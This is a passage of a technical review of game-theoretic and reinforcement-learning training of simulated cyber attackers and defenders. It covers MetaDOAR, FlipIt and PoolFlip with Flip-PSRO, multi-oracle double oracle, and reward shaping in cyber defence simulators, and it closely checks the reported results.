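The security implications of these scores are harder to judge because they average the attacker's and the defender's utilities. The paper describes the game as zero-sum, but then the average would always be zero, so the experiments must have used general-sum payoffs like those in *CyGym*. A higher average could mean that the defender got more work done or that the attacker compromised more machines.

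Speed and memory tests covered networks of up to 20,000 machines, and at that size the multi-agent baselines ran out of memory. MetaDOAR was usually about as fast as DOAR and used about as much memory, so its clearer advantage was over the other methods. On 1,000 machines, MetaDOAR needed about 1.4 gigabytes and a reported 1.3 milliseconds to build the payoff matrix, though that time is presumably for a single simulated step.

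### What a partial search can miss

Suppose a company runs two backup servers, and an attacker gains 10 by disabling both in the same step but nothing by disabling only one. Each attack reduces its reward by 1. DOAR's search would score each attack separately at −1, which is worse than doing nothing. With $\tau=0.5$, it would still attack both servers by chance about 1.4 per cent of the time, and the critic might then learn that the combination is worth 8. But the search would never use the critic to score the combination. With MetaDOAR on a network of ten machines, the attacker could not try the combination at all, because only one machine passes the filter.

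If the loop stopped there, the defender would appear safe, although a better attacker could gain 8. *CyGym* acknowledges that its search can miss such combinations, but argues that the loop needs only a better response, not the best one. That is true as long as the search keeps finding improvements. SNARES relied on the same idea for road checkpoints, but it ran an exact integer program before concluding that no improvement was left. DOAR and MetaDOAR have no such check.

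The learned attackers sometimes earned less than attackers that chose their actions at random. Against the preset defence in *CyGym*, the random attacker earned 1,044 and the learned attacker earned 840. Against a random defence in the zero-day game, they earned 712 and 645. Neither defence was the one that the learned attacker had trained against, so these results don't prove that its training failed. But they show that a learned attacker's score can make a defence look much safer than it is.

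Lanier and Vorobeychik prove a bound on what the filter can cost. Let $\Delta$ be the largest loss in value, in any state, from having to choose among the selected machines. The policy's total value then falls short of the best response by at most

$$\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With the paper's discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, a loss of 0.1 at each step could add up to 10. The proof assumes that the player knows the exact value of every action and always chooses the best one that passes the filter. The experiments didn't measure $\Delta$, so we can't use the bound to tell how good the learned responses are.

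They also tested looser filters on 1,000 machines. Average utility was 138.7 with the usual filter, 138.9 with one that let through five times as many machines, and 135.1 with one that let through fifty times as many. They conclude that exposing nearly all the machines slightly reduces performance. But by their formula, the loosest filter selects only 150 of the 1,000. The utilities are also averaged over both players, so they can't show whether a wider search would have found a stronger attack.

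A restricted search can hide a weakness, as it did in poker. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes local best response, a method that looks only two actions ahead and considers only a few bets. It still found that leading poker programs were highly exploitable, because they misinterpreted bet sizes they had not planned for. One program planned for only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and going all-in. The search failed to exploit that program when limited to the same four actions. Similarly, a defender and an attacker who use the same filter could both miss the same weakness.

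A safer design uses the shortcut to suggest actions and a full search to check the result, as CAP-DO does for related inspection games. Wang and colleagues can run the full search because each player picks exactly three of at most 40 targets. If players could pick any number of the 40 targets, there would be about a trillion combinations.

Ten machines have only 1,024 subsets, so researchers could train an attacker that considers all of them and test it against a finished defence. Neither the DOAR nor the MetaDOAR experiments include such a test. For larger networks, a full check would need an exact optimisation method or a different kind of search. Timbers and colleagues also suggest recording how much training it takes to exploit a policy, since two policies can be equally exploitable in theory while one is much harder to exploit in practice.

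### False traffic jams

Continuous actions also work in physical systems where an attacker can interfere everywhere at once. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) models an attacker who feeds false travel times to a navigation app so that drivers take slower routes. The attacker chooses a delay for every road, and the defender decides at each step whether to raise an alarm. A correct alarm ends the attack, while a false one incurs a fixed penalty. Both oracles use proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning method, and the pools start with "no attack" and "no defence". On the 76-segment road network of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, the learned defence limited the increase in total travel time to 38 per cent against the learned attacker. It outperformed the best alternative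 defence by 14 per cent, and the learned attack was 22 per cent more effective than the best alternative attack.

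## PoolFlip: what changes when the matrix records control instead of reward

On large networks, the hard part was the oracle, which had to search among millions of possible actions. *PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) studies a game with one resource and three actions, which an ordinary reinforcement learner can handle. This makes it easier to see the effect of what the payoff matrix records, which can be the defender's reward, how often the defender keeps enough control of the resource, or how far the defender falls short of a specialist.

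### FlipIt, the game of stealthy takeover

PoolFlip extends FlipIt, a game that van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) designed to model attackers who take over a system completely without alerting its owner. The resource may be a password, a cryptographic key or a whole company network. In their illustration, each player has a button and a light. Pressing the button, called a flip, gives the player control of the resource and has a cost. The light flashes only if the press changes who is in control. Neither player sees the other's panel, so a player can find out who is in control only by flipping.

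A player's benefit is the share of time it spends in control minus its average spending on flips:

$$\beta_i=\gamma_i-k_i\alpha_i.$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is player $i$'s share of time in control, $k_i$ is the cost of a flip, and $\alpha_i$ is the number of flips per unit of time. The two shares add up to 1, so the game would be zero-sum if payoffs depended only on control. The flip costs make it general-sum, because the cost to one player is not a gain for the other.

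In the simplest version, both players flip at regular intervals from a random starting time and learn nothing along the way. Suppose the attacker flips no more often than the defender. Between two of the defender's flips, the attacker flips with probability $\alpha_1/\alpha_0$, on average halfway through the interval. It therefore controls the resource $\alpha_1/(2\alpha_0)$ of the time, and its benefit is

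$$\alpha_1\left(\frac{1}{2\alpha_0}-k_1\right).$$

If the defender flips more often than once every $2k_1$ units of time, the bracket is negative and the attacker's best option is not to play.

When both players have the same cost $k$ per flip, each flips once every $2k$ units of time in equilibrium, or every four units if $k=2$. Each player then controls the resource half the time and spends 0.5 per unit of time, so its benefit is 0. If the defender's cost falls to 1, it still flips every four units, but the attacker flips only every eight. The defender now controls the resource 75 per cent of the time and has a benefit of 0.5, while the attacker still gets 0. For this reason, van Dijk and colleagues recommend systems that are easy to reset, such as virtual machines that a company can restore from a clean copy.

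Resetting at regular intervals makes the defender vulnerable if the attacker learns the time of the last reset whenever it flips. The attacker can then flip right after each reset and keep control most of the time. The defender can prevent this by drawing the intervals from an exponential distribution, because the time since the last reset then doesn't help the attacker predict the next one.

*QFlip* (Oakley and Oprea, 2019) uses reinforcement learning to find good times to flip against one opponent with a fixed pattern. The player learns during the game and often cannot tell when it lost control, so it cannot calculate its benefit at each step. *QFlip* therefore trains it with a substitute reward, which is 0 for waiting, $-k_1$ for a flip while already in control, and $(\rho-k_1)/c$ for a flip that regains control. Here $k_1$ is the flip cost, $\rho$ is an estimate of the opponent's average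 time between moves, and $c$ is a scaling constant. With suitable observations, the player converged to the best strategy against a periodic opponent. It also usually outperformed an earlier greedy method that knew the opponent's timing distribution in advance.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for FlipIt Security Game* (2020) extended this work to more than two players. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) builds on the periodic game to study attacks that involve insiders. Cadet and colleagues object that the earlier learned players needed long exposure to a single opponent. A deployed defence has to cope with an unfamiliar attacker straight away.

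### Sleep, check or flip

PoolFlip divides time into steps and lets players check who controls the resource without taking it. In the main experiments, a game lasts 100 steps. A player loses 1 for a check, 2 for a flip and nothing for sleeping. The owner of the resource gains 1 per step, and the defender owns it at the start. If both players flip in the same step, the current owner keeps the resource. A player's information about who owns the resource, and since when, may be out of date until that player next checks or flips.

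Under these rules, a defender who flips at every step always keeps control, but it gains 100 points for control and loses 200 for flipping, so it finishes with a reward of −100. Each per cent of control is worth 1 point over a game, so subtracting a defender's reward from its control percentage gives the number of points it lost to checks and flips.

The pool contains five hand-written attackers, each with a random initial delay.

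| Attacker | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Periodic | flips every 4 steps |
| Burst | flips three times in a row, then pauses |
| Awakening | flips with probability $1-e^{-0.05t}$, where $t$ is the number of steps since its last flip |
| Periodic Check | checks every 4 steps and, if it has lost control, flips at the next scheduled time |
| Aggressive Check | checks every 4 steps and, if it has lost control, flips in the next step |

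The Periodic attacker flips as often as in the FlipIt equilibrium when each flip costs 2. In that equilibrium, a defender that flips at regular intervals without feedback earns nothing. A PoolFlip defender can do much better if it learns when the attacker flips and flips in the same steps. Since the owner wins ties, the defender then keeps control throughout and spends 50 on flips, for a reward of about 50. A defender trained only against this attacker reached a reward of 46.5.

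How well each hand-written defence did depended on the cost of a check relative to a flip. When a check cost half as much as a flip, the Awakening rule was the best defence. When Cadet and colleagues reduced that to a twentieth, the best rule was to check at every step and flip as soon as the defender lost control.

### Flip-PSRO line by line

Flip-PSRO, the training method for PoolFlip, works as follows.

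1. Put the five attackers in the pool and give them equal weights.
2. At the start of each episode, draw an attacker according to the weights and train the defender against it. The learner is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also trained the players in the traffic game. An iteration has 100 episodes, and the defender's network changes after every ten.
3. Play the current defender against every attacker in the pool and enter the results in the matrix.
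4. If the matrix records win rates or gaps, calculate new weights from it. If it records reward, use equal weights again.
5. If self-play is switched on, add the current defender to the pool of opponents.
6. Repeat from step 2, and return the current defender at the end. The main runs had 200 iterations.

Flip-PSRO returns a single defender policy instead of keeping a pool of defenders, as standard PSRO does. With self-play switched off, the attacker pool stays fixed at five known opponents, and the matrix is used only to set how much the defender practises against each one.

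Step 4 means that when the matrix records reward, its entries never influence training, because the attackers keep equal weights whatever the rewards are. This version therefore differs from one that records control in both the utility in the matrix and whether the loop uses the matrix.

### Win rates, gaps and weights

To measure control, Cadet and colleagues calculate the fraction of the $T$ steps in which the defender owns the resource:

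$$\text{own}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1[\text{the defender owns the resource at step }t].$$

The defender wins a game if this fraction reaches a target of 50 or 70 per cent. The win rate by ownership is the share of games it wins. A defender that owns the resource for 71 per cent of every game therefore has the same win rate as one that owns it for 99 per cent. Neither target accounts for the cost of control.

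The other new utility is the gap to a specialist, a defender trained against one attacker only. If $r(S_H,H)$ is the specialist's average reward against attacker $H$ and $r(i,H)$ is that of defender $i$, then

$$\text{Gap}(i,H)=\max\bigl(0,\;r(S_H,H)-r(i,H)\bigr).$$

This estimates regret, using the specialist in place of the best response, much like the payoff in MIRROR's patrol games. It requires an extra training run for each attacker in the pool. The program then rescales the gaps so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1.

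Finally, the softmax function turns the scores $x_j$ into weights:

$$\sigma_j=\frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}}.$$

The table uses the defender trained with equal weights as an example. It shows the weights that defender's results would produce in the next iteration if the matrix recorded gaps, or if it recorded wins with a 50 per cent target.

| Attacker | Specialist's reward | This defender's reward | Gap | Rescaled gap | Weight from gaps | Control | Weight from 50% target |
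|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 46.5 | 11.1 | 35.4 | 1 | 0.35 | 39.0% | 0.32 |
| Burst | 42.0 | 26.7 | 15.3 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 67.7% | 0.12 |
| Awakening | 30.1 | 25.0 | 5.1 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 66.6% | 0.12 |
| Periodic Check | 57.8 | 56.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.13 | 85.4% | 0.12 |
| Aggressive Check | 23.7 | 9.3 | 14.4 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 43.8% | 0.32 |

The last column assumes that the defender loses every game to Periodic and Aggressive Check and wins all the others, which is roughly what the averages and their spread imply. It also assumes that a lower win rate leads to a higher weight.

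The two utilities give Burst different priorities. The defender controls the resource for two thirds of the time against this attacker, so Burst counts as solved under a 50 per cent target. But a specialist earns 15.3 points more than the defender, so Burst still gets nearly a fifth of the training when the utility is the gap. Against Aggressive Check, the defender misses the 50 per cent target because it loses control for more than half the game, but even the specialist earns only 23.7, so there is less to gain from further practice.

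Either way, the weights stay fairly close to equal. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, no attacker's weight can be more than $e$ (about 2.7) times another's. With five attackers, every weight lies between 0.08 and 0.40.

Rescaling the gaps also hides how large they are. If a nearly perfect defender had gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the program would still treat the last attacker as a severe problem and the first as no problem. But with a win rate, the weights become equal once the defender reaches its target against everyone. The defender trained with the 50 per cent target finished with average control of at least 61.8 per cent against every attacker, so its weights were probably almost equal late in training.

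### Two details the algorithm leaves open

The published formula applies softmax directly to the utilities and is meant to prioritise the most difficult opponents. That works for gaps, since a larger gap means a worse result, but with the defender's win rate it would prioritise the easiest opponents. If the defender wins 90 per cent of its games against one attacker and 20 per cent against another, the formula as written gives the first attacker a weight of 0.67 and the second 0.33. Using loss rates instead of win rates would swap the weights.

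The results suggest that the experiments used loss rates or something equivalent. Compared with equal weights, the 50 per cent target raised the defender's reward by 25.7 points against Periodic and 7.1 against Aggressive Check, the two attackers that had kept it below 50 per cent control. Its reward against the other three fell or rose by at most 2.6 points. Cadet and colleagues also describe the 70 per cent version as prioritising Periodic and Aggressive Check. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, gives an explicit rule for prioritising harder opponents. Their StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, weights an opponent that it beats with probability $x$ by $(1-x)^p$ for some positive $p$, so opponents it always beats get no weight.

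The algorithm also does not specify which reward the PPO learner maximises. The chosen utility is used only to fill the matrix and calculate the weights, so the defender presumably keeps learning from the ordinary game reward of ownership minus costs. The results support this reading. A learner rewarded only for control could guarantee full control by flipping at every step, but its game reward would be −100. The defenders trained with ownership targets had average control of 76 to 81 per cent and clearly positive rewards. In the guide to xcadet's *PoolFlip* code, the example command for Flip-PSRO uses equal weights, so it does not clarify the sign or the training reward.

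If this reading is right, changing the matrix from reward to control only changed which attackers the defender trained against, and did not make the defender give more weight to control.

### Results against the five attackers

The table shows the defender's average reward against each attacker, then its average reward and average control across all five, as printed in the paper. Iterated best response here means training the defender against one attacker after another, in the order Awakening, Burst, Periodic, Periodic Check and Aggressive Check.

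| Defender | Periodic | Burst | Awakening | Periodic Check | Aggressive Check | Average reward | Average control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate specialists | 46.5 | 42.0 | 30.1 | 57.8 | 23.7 | 40.0 | – |
| Best hand-written rule | −4.9 | 10.8 | 23.1 | 34.7 | 5.5 | 13.8 | – |
| Iterated best response | 21.9 | 9.2 | 25.3 | 37.1 | 23.5 | 23.2 | – |
| Equal weights | 11.1 | 26.7 | 25.0 | 56.9 | 9.3 | 25.8 | 60.5% |
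| Gap to specialist | 24.9 | 26.7 | 24.8 | 35.7 | 22.2 | 28.9 | 72.3% |
| 50% ownership target | 36.8 | 27.1 | 27.6 | 47.4 | 16.4 | 31.1 | 76.3% |
| 70% ownership target | 43.5 | 9.3 | 22.3 | 46.6 | 15.4 | 27.4 | 81.1% |

The printed average for the gap version looks wrong. Its five rewards average 26.9, which would put it only 1.1 points above equal weights and slightly below the 70 per cent target. (The five rewards for iterated best response average 23.4, a negligible difference from the printed 23.2.)

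The defender trained by iterated best response seems to have forgotten much of what it learned. It scored 23.5 against Aggressive Check, its last training opponent, which was almost as much as the specialist scored. But it scored 9.2 against Burst, its second opponent, where the specialist scored 42. Training with equal weights avoided some of this forgetting, but the defender neglected attackers that required unusual timing, such as Periodic.

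The 50 per cent target gave the best average reward, even though the matrix recorded only whether the defender had kept enough control. Control earns reward, and the learner was presumably still avoiding unnecessary costs. The extra practice was also against Periodic, where the equal-weights defender had the most to gain.

Subtracting reward from control gives the number of points the defender used on checks and flips. With equal weights, it used about 35 per game. With the 50 per cent target, it used about 45 and gained 16 more steps of control, which was well worth the extra points. With the 70 per cent target, it used about 54 and gained only five more steps.

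The 70 per cent defender did much of its additional spending against Burst. It controlled the resource 69.9 per cent of the time against this attacker, compared with 67.0 per cent for the 50 per cent defender, but spent about 61 points instead of 40. Because its average was so close to the target, the program would have counted many narrow misses as full losses and kept assigning it more practice against Burst.

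An organisation might still prefer the 70 per cent defender if losing control is very harmful. On these averages, that defender is the better choice if each step of control is worth more than about 1.8 points instead of 1. But the organisation could put this higher value directly into the training reward, since PoolFlip allows different values for owning a resource. The learner would then weigh each additional flip against the real value of control. The experiments don't test this.

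The smaller differences in average reward may not be reliable, because Cadet and colleagues evaluated each learned policy over 100 episodes but do not report repeated training runs. A different random seed could easily produce a different ranking. The differences in average control are larger, at least between equal weights and the ownership targets.

### Attackers outside the pool

Cadet and colleagues then tested the defenders on seven new attackers from the same families as before but with different timing. The numbers in brackets are the period and, for Burst, the number of consecutive flips.

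| New attacker | Iterated best response | Equal weights | 50% target | 70% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic (6) | −10.4 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 4.2 |
| Periodic (8) | 36.8 | 55.1 | 45.9 | 47.2 |
| Burst (8, 6) | −19.0 | −11.0 | 4.2 | −12.4 |
| Burst (16, 3) | 27.9 | 24.0 | 37.2 | 26.7 |
| Periodic Check (8) | 43.0 | 37.4 | 49.4 | 46.6 |
| Aggressive Check (6) | −10.9 | 14.6 | 29.9 | 4.2 |
| Aggressive Check (8) | 32.1 | 55.5 | 30.1 | 24.3 |
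| Average | 14.2 | 27.2 | 32.3 | 20.1 |

The paper's abstract reports that Flip-PSRO was twice as effective as the baseline against unfamiliar attackers. The baseline, iterated best response, averaged 14.2, while the 50 per cent ownership target averaged 32.3. But equal weights alone raised the average to 27.2, so 13 of the 18 points came from training against a mixture of attackers and the other five from the ownership target.

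Even that smaller gain depends on the target. Raising it to 70 per cent lowered the average to 20.1, seven points below equal weights. The 50 per cent defender did better than the equal-weights defender against five of the seven attackers, but 25 points worse against the slower version of Aggressive Check. The paper gives no figures for the gap version but reports that it also struggled against unseen attackers. Cadet and colleagues suspect that a utility based on performance against the training attackers makes the defender generalise less well.

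The defenders generally did better when the new period was a multiple of the old one. A defender who flips every four steps in time with its opponent also meets every flip of an attacker with a period of eight, but an attacker with a period of six makes some of its flips between the defender's. Cadet and colleagues similarly explain that an attacker with a doubled period looks to the defender like a familiar one waiting for its next opportunity.

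None of the seven attackers was designed to exploit the defender it faced. The results therefore measure how well a defence copes with small changes in familiar behaviour, which matters for threats such as variants of known malware. They show little about how the defence would perform against an attacker who studied it first. Measuring that would require an exploitability test like those used for poker.

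### The self-play stalemate

In a separate experiment, Cadet and colleagues expanded the pool by adding earlier versions of the trained agent as opponents. This was possible because both players have the same actions and rewards. A flip still cost 2, but a check cost only 0.1, and all opponents had equal weights.

The agent soon learned to check often and flip when it had lost control, much like the best hand-written rule for these costs. It then played against copies of itself that did the same. When the researchers paired a version from iteration 6 with one from iteration 97, the two kept taking the resource back from each other, and neither gained an advantage. The agent's performance against the hand-written attackers got worse because its training aimed to improve on its earlier versions.

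This stalemate is not an equilibrium. Suppose one player flips while the other checks, and they swap roles at every step. Every two steps, each player gains 1 point and spends 2.1, which adds up to a loss of 55 points over a full game. A player who slept throughout would lose nothing. The stalemate would not be an equilibrium even if only control mattered, because a player could keep the resource permanently by flipping at every step.

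Frequent checking can persist because the agent trained against a mixture of opponents. It works well against the hand-written ones, so training can reinforce it even though the agent did badly against its own copies. Cadet and colleagues expect self-play to help more in games with a larger choice of actions.

### Why the weights carry no equilibrium guarantee

With a fixed pool, Flip-PSRO never looks for a better attacker, whereas double oracle would. If the defender has a weakness that none of the five attackers exploits, it will not appear in the matrix, however accurate the entries are.

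Softmax weights also differ from an equilibrium within the pool. Every attacker keeps some weight, even if a rational attacker would never behave that way. And the weights depend only on how well the defender does. In a general-sum game, an attacker may be difficult for the defender but spend so much on flips that it would be better off doing something else. The equilibrium analysis of FlipIt accounts for this, so it predicts that attackers may drop out.

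The loop may not settle even when the pool contains every attacker. Suppose there are two attackers, A and B, and two defender policies, one that always beats A and always loses to B, and one that does the reverse. If the current defender beats only A, its loss rate is 0 against A and 1 against B, so softmax gives A a weight of 0.27 and B a weight of 0.73. The best response is the policy that beats B. Switching to it reverses the weights, which makes the first policy the best response again. An exact learner would alternate between the two policies forever, and whichever one it returned would always lose to one of the attackers.

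Double oracle would keep both policies and choose between them with equal probability, which guarantees a win half the time. Flip-PSRO's learner could in principle find one policy that randomises in the same way. PPO also changes the defender gradually, which may prevent large swings. The training curves in the paper were steadier than those for iterated best response, but Cadet and colleagues leave convergence guarantees to future work.

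## Autonomous cyber defence: several learners and shaped training rewards

Flip-PSRO trained its defender against five fixed attackers. *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps searching for new strategies for both sides. It uses double oracle to evaluate defenders trained by deep reinforcement learning for simulated computer networks. It modifies the algorithm by letting several learning methods propose responses and by using a shaped training reward meant to make each response faster to learn.

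The work on several learners grew out of a British defence research programme, Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence. A poster about the programme, *AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024), explains that its defenders need to be robust from the start because the armed forces may deploy them where poor connectivity and security rules prevent retraining. They may also face opponents with the resources to invent new attacks. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (Miles, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that defenders in early experiments overfitted to attackers with hand-written behaviour. A survey from the same programme, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Palmer, Parry and colleagues, 2023), had already recommended more work on limiting exploitability, including the learned best responses that PSRO uses.

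### Several learners, one matrix

Lanier and Vorobeychik used a single learner for each side. Palmer and colleagues allow multiple response oracles because researchers keep publishing new learning methods for cyber defence, and nobody knows in advance which will work best against a given mixture of attackers. In each round, every learner on a side trains its own response to the opponent's mixture, and all the responses enter the pool. The rest of the loop is unchanged, so the equilibrium of the enlarged game determines how often to use each policy.

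The result is a weighted ensemble of defenders, possibly from different learners. The weights can differ greatly from what a ranking by average score would suggest. Suppose learners P, Q and R have each produced one defender, and the attacker's pool contains a fast attack and a stealthy one. The table gives the defender's losses in a zero-sum game.

| Defender from learner | Loss to fast attack | Loss to stealthy attack | Plain average | Equilibrium weight |
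|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 7 | 4.5 | 0.375 |
| Q | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 0.625 |
| R | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Q has the worst average but gets the most weight, because the attacker uses the stealthy attack three times out of four in equilibrium and Q handles it best. The mixture of P and Q loses 5.75 on average to either attack, so including R, which always loses 6, would not help the defender. Adding a second copy of the fast attack to the pool would change the plain averages but not the defender's equilibrium weights. The equilibrium is therefore a better basis for comparing learners when the pool contains many near-duplicates.

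A learner with a weight of zero can still be useful. The 5.75 holds only if the attacker cannot find out which defender is running before it chooses an attack. If it can, it will use the stealthy attack against P and the fast one against Q, and the mixture will lose 7.625 on average. The defender from R would then be the best choice.

Using several learners also makes the loop's stopping test stricter, because the loop stops only when all of them fail to find an improvement. If three learners each had an independent 50 per cent chance of missing an attack, all three would miss it one time in eight. In practice their failures are unlikely to be independent, since they act in the same simulator with the same actions. Additional learners also require more computation. With three per side instead of one, ten rounds produce 30 policies per side, so the matrix has 900 pairings to simulate instead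 of 100.

### An exploitability below zero

Miles gives exploitability figures for the multiple-oracle framework, which BAE Systems developed. They measure how much the attacker gains by switching from its current mixture $\sigma_R$ to a newly trained response $\hat\pi_R$, while the defender keeps its mixture $\sigma_B$:

$$u_R(\hat\pi_R,\sigma_B)-u_R(\sigma_R,\sigma_B).$$

This is an estimate of the attacker's regret alone, not the sum of both players' regrets.

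| Simulator | Attacker's learning method | Initial exploitability | Final exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE Challenge 2 | PPO | 39.52 | −12.50 |
| PrimAITE | genetic algorithm | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

CAGE Challenge 2 is a public competition environment with a network of 13 hosts, and PrimAITE is a training simulator from the British programme. Their payoffs are on different scales, so the two rows cannot be compared.

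True regret cannot be negative, because the attacker can always keep its current mixture and gain 0. The −12.50 in the first result means that the new attacker did worse than the attackers already in the pool. It measures how far the search for a better attacker fell short, so a final figure of −50 would not indicate a safer defence than −12.50. Miles nevertheless describes the result as a 132 per cent reduction and concludes that the attacker was unable to win.

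PPO found an improvement of 39.52 at the beginning and none at the end, which suggests that the defence became harder for PPO to exploit. In PrimAITE, the genetic algorithm still found a small improvement. A different method or a longer training run could find a larger improvement in either case.

### Shaping the reward without changing the best response

Training takes up most of the computing time in each round, and designers often try to speed it up by rewarding intermediate progress. But these extra rewards can change which policy is best, as with the guard's bonus for site visits.

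Suppose a defender loses 0.4 for each step that a machine spends under the attacker's control. To encourage quick repairs, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every cleaning. A defender who prevents an intrusion gets 0, but one who lets the attacker in and cleans the machine a step later gets 0.6 each time. The best response to the new reward is therefore to let the attacker in repeatedly. In a double oracle loop, the learner would then keep producing defenders that do badly in the payoff matrix, and the loop might stop because none of them improved on the pool.

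Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, the potential, that gives every state a number for how promising it looks. When the game moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the learner receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})
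=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl[\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})-\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\bigr]
=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. For example, $\Phi(s_1)$ appears as $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first step and as $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the second. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ doesn't depend on what the learner does. If the designer also sets the potential to 0 at the end of the episode, shaping lowers every policy's expected total by the same amount. The ranking of the policies against any fixed mixture of opponents therefore stays the same, and so does the best response.

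In the example, let $\Phi$ be 0 when the machine is clean and −10 when the attacker controls it, with $\gamma=0.99$. The intrusion adds −9.9 to the reward. Cleaning the machine one step later adds 10, which is worth 9.9 after discounting. The defender gets immediate feedback on both events but gains nothing from repeating them.

The condition on the final potential matters in cyber defence because simulated episodes often stop after a fixed number of steps. After 100 steps with $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $\gamma^T$ is still 0.37. If the designer leaves the final potential in place, the learner is rewarded for ending in a network state with high potential, even if reaching that state works against its real objective.

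Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, cite a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues that policy invariance requires shaping of this form. They consider it an open question whether designers can construct a suitable potential when the defender sees only part of the network. The cancellation itself does not require full information, since it works for any number calculated from what the defender has observed. The hard part is finding a number that helps. *Ask the Expert* (2026) tests one candidate in the first two CAGE challenges:

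$$r'_t=r_t+\lambda\,\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(o_{t+1})-\Phi(o_t)\bigr].$$

Here $o_t$ is the defender's observation, and $\Phi(o_t)$ is the negative of a threat score that rises with the severity of the visible compromises and the importance of the hosts. The experiments use $\lambda$ values of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, which only rescale the potential.

A double oracle loop offers another possible source of potentials. The ideal potential of a state is the highest total reward that the learner can expect from there. It makes the shaped reward average 0 for a best action and negative for any other, so the learner immediately receives the full loss in expected reward from a mistake. Nobody knows these values before training, but the critics of earlier policies have already estimated similar ones. An old estimate may be a good guide if the opponent's mixture has changed only a little since the last round. After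 a large change, it may slow the learner down, but it will not change the best response.

Shaping guarantees only that the best policy stays the best. A learner that stops before finding it may end up with a better or worse policy than it would have found without shaping. The payoff matrix should therefore record the original utility. This also keeps its entries comparable when learners use different potentials, since each potential subtracts its own constant from the return.

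### When more feedback trains a worse defender

Most cyber defence simulators use dense rewards, which give feedback at nearly every step and often combine many penalties. Sparse rewards give feedback only in a few situations. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis compared the two kinds in 2025, and did so again in 2026 with more rewards and a second simulator.

Bates and colleagues first needed a measure that did not depend on any of the training rewards. Simulators usually calculate the reward at the end of a step, after both players have moved. If two machines are already compromised, and the attacker takes over a third that the defender cleans in the same step, the reward reflects only two. The researchers therefore count the compromised machines during the step and at its end, and use the higher number.

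Their main tests used Yawning Titan, a simple simulator, with networks of 2 to 50 machines in a line. The attacker enters at one end, attacks in 90 per cent of the steps and always succeeds. The defender can scan the network, restore a machine or place a decoy. The table shows the average number of compromised machines on the 50-machine network over 25 PPO training runs per entry. Lower is better.

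| Training reward per step | Attacker moves first | Defender moves first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 0.90 | 1.36 | 26.98 |
| +1 if none is compromised, −1 if all are | 0.90 | 0.81 | 18.04 |
| −1 if all machines are compromised | 22.84 | 24.33 | 33.10 |
| −1 for each compromised machine | 12.53 | 8.42 | 32.39 |
| −1 for each compromised machine, plus penalties for actions | 10.05 | 6.71 | 31.44 |

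When the attacker moves first, the best possible score is 0.90, because the defender can only clean up after each successful attack. All 25 runs with each of the first two rewards reached this score, and none of the runs with the other three did.

The two simplest penalties failed for different reasons. A penalty that applies only when all 50 machines are compromised is a poor objective because a defender who saves a single machine already gets the highest possible reward. Bates and colleagues also point out that the feedback disappears as the defender improves. A penalty for each compromised machine closely matches the measure used in the evaluation. A defender who cleaned up after every attack would have no compromised machines at the end of each step and receive the maximum reward of 0. The best policy under this reward was the right one, but the learner failed to find it. Preserving the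 best response, as potential-based shaping does, therefore doesn't guarantee a good defender after limited training.

Dense rewards were better in one setting of *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), in which the defender moved first and had no decoys. The attacker had the last move in every step, so the network could end a step clean only if the attacker did nothing, which happened 10 per cent of the time. The reward for a clean network was therefore too rare to learn from. With 10 machines, defenders trained on that reward left 3.91 machines compromised on average, compared with 1.76 for those trained on the penalty per machine. With 50 machines, the averages were 12.68 and 8.30.

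A sparse positive reward works only if the learner encounters it often enough. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that their episodes start with a clean network, or close to one, which makes the first rewards easy to find. In *CyGym*, where the attacker permanently owns several devices, the defender might never earn a reward for a completely clean network.

The second simulator in the 2026 study was MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE Challenge 2 in which the attacker tries to move from ordinary users' computers to an operational server. The reward for a clean network, which had to be adapted slightly, led to 1.29 compromised hosts on average, compared with 1.41 for the standard CAGE reward. But the standard reward did better in the worst 5 per cent of cases, with 2.02 compromised hosts against 3.11.

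The behaviour of the two defenders differed more than their average scores:

| Average events per episode | Sparse positive reward | Standard CAGE reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gains privileged access in the operational subnet | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Attacker gains privileged access in the enterprise subnet | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |

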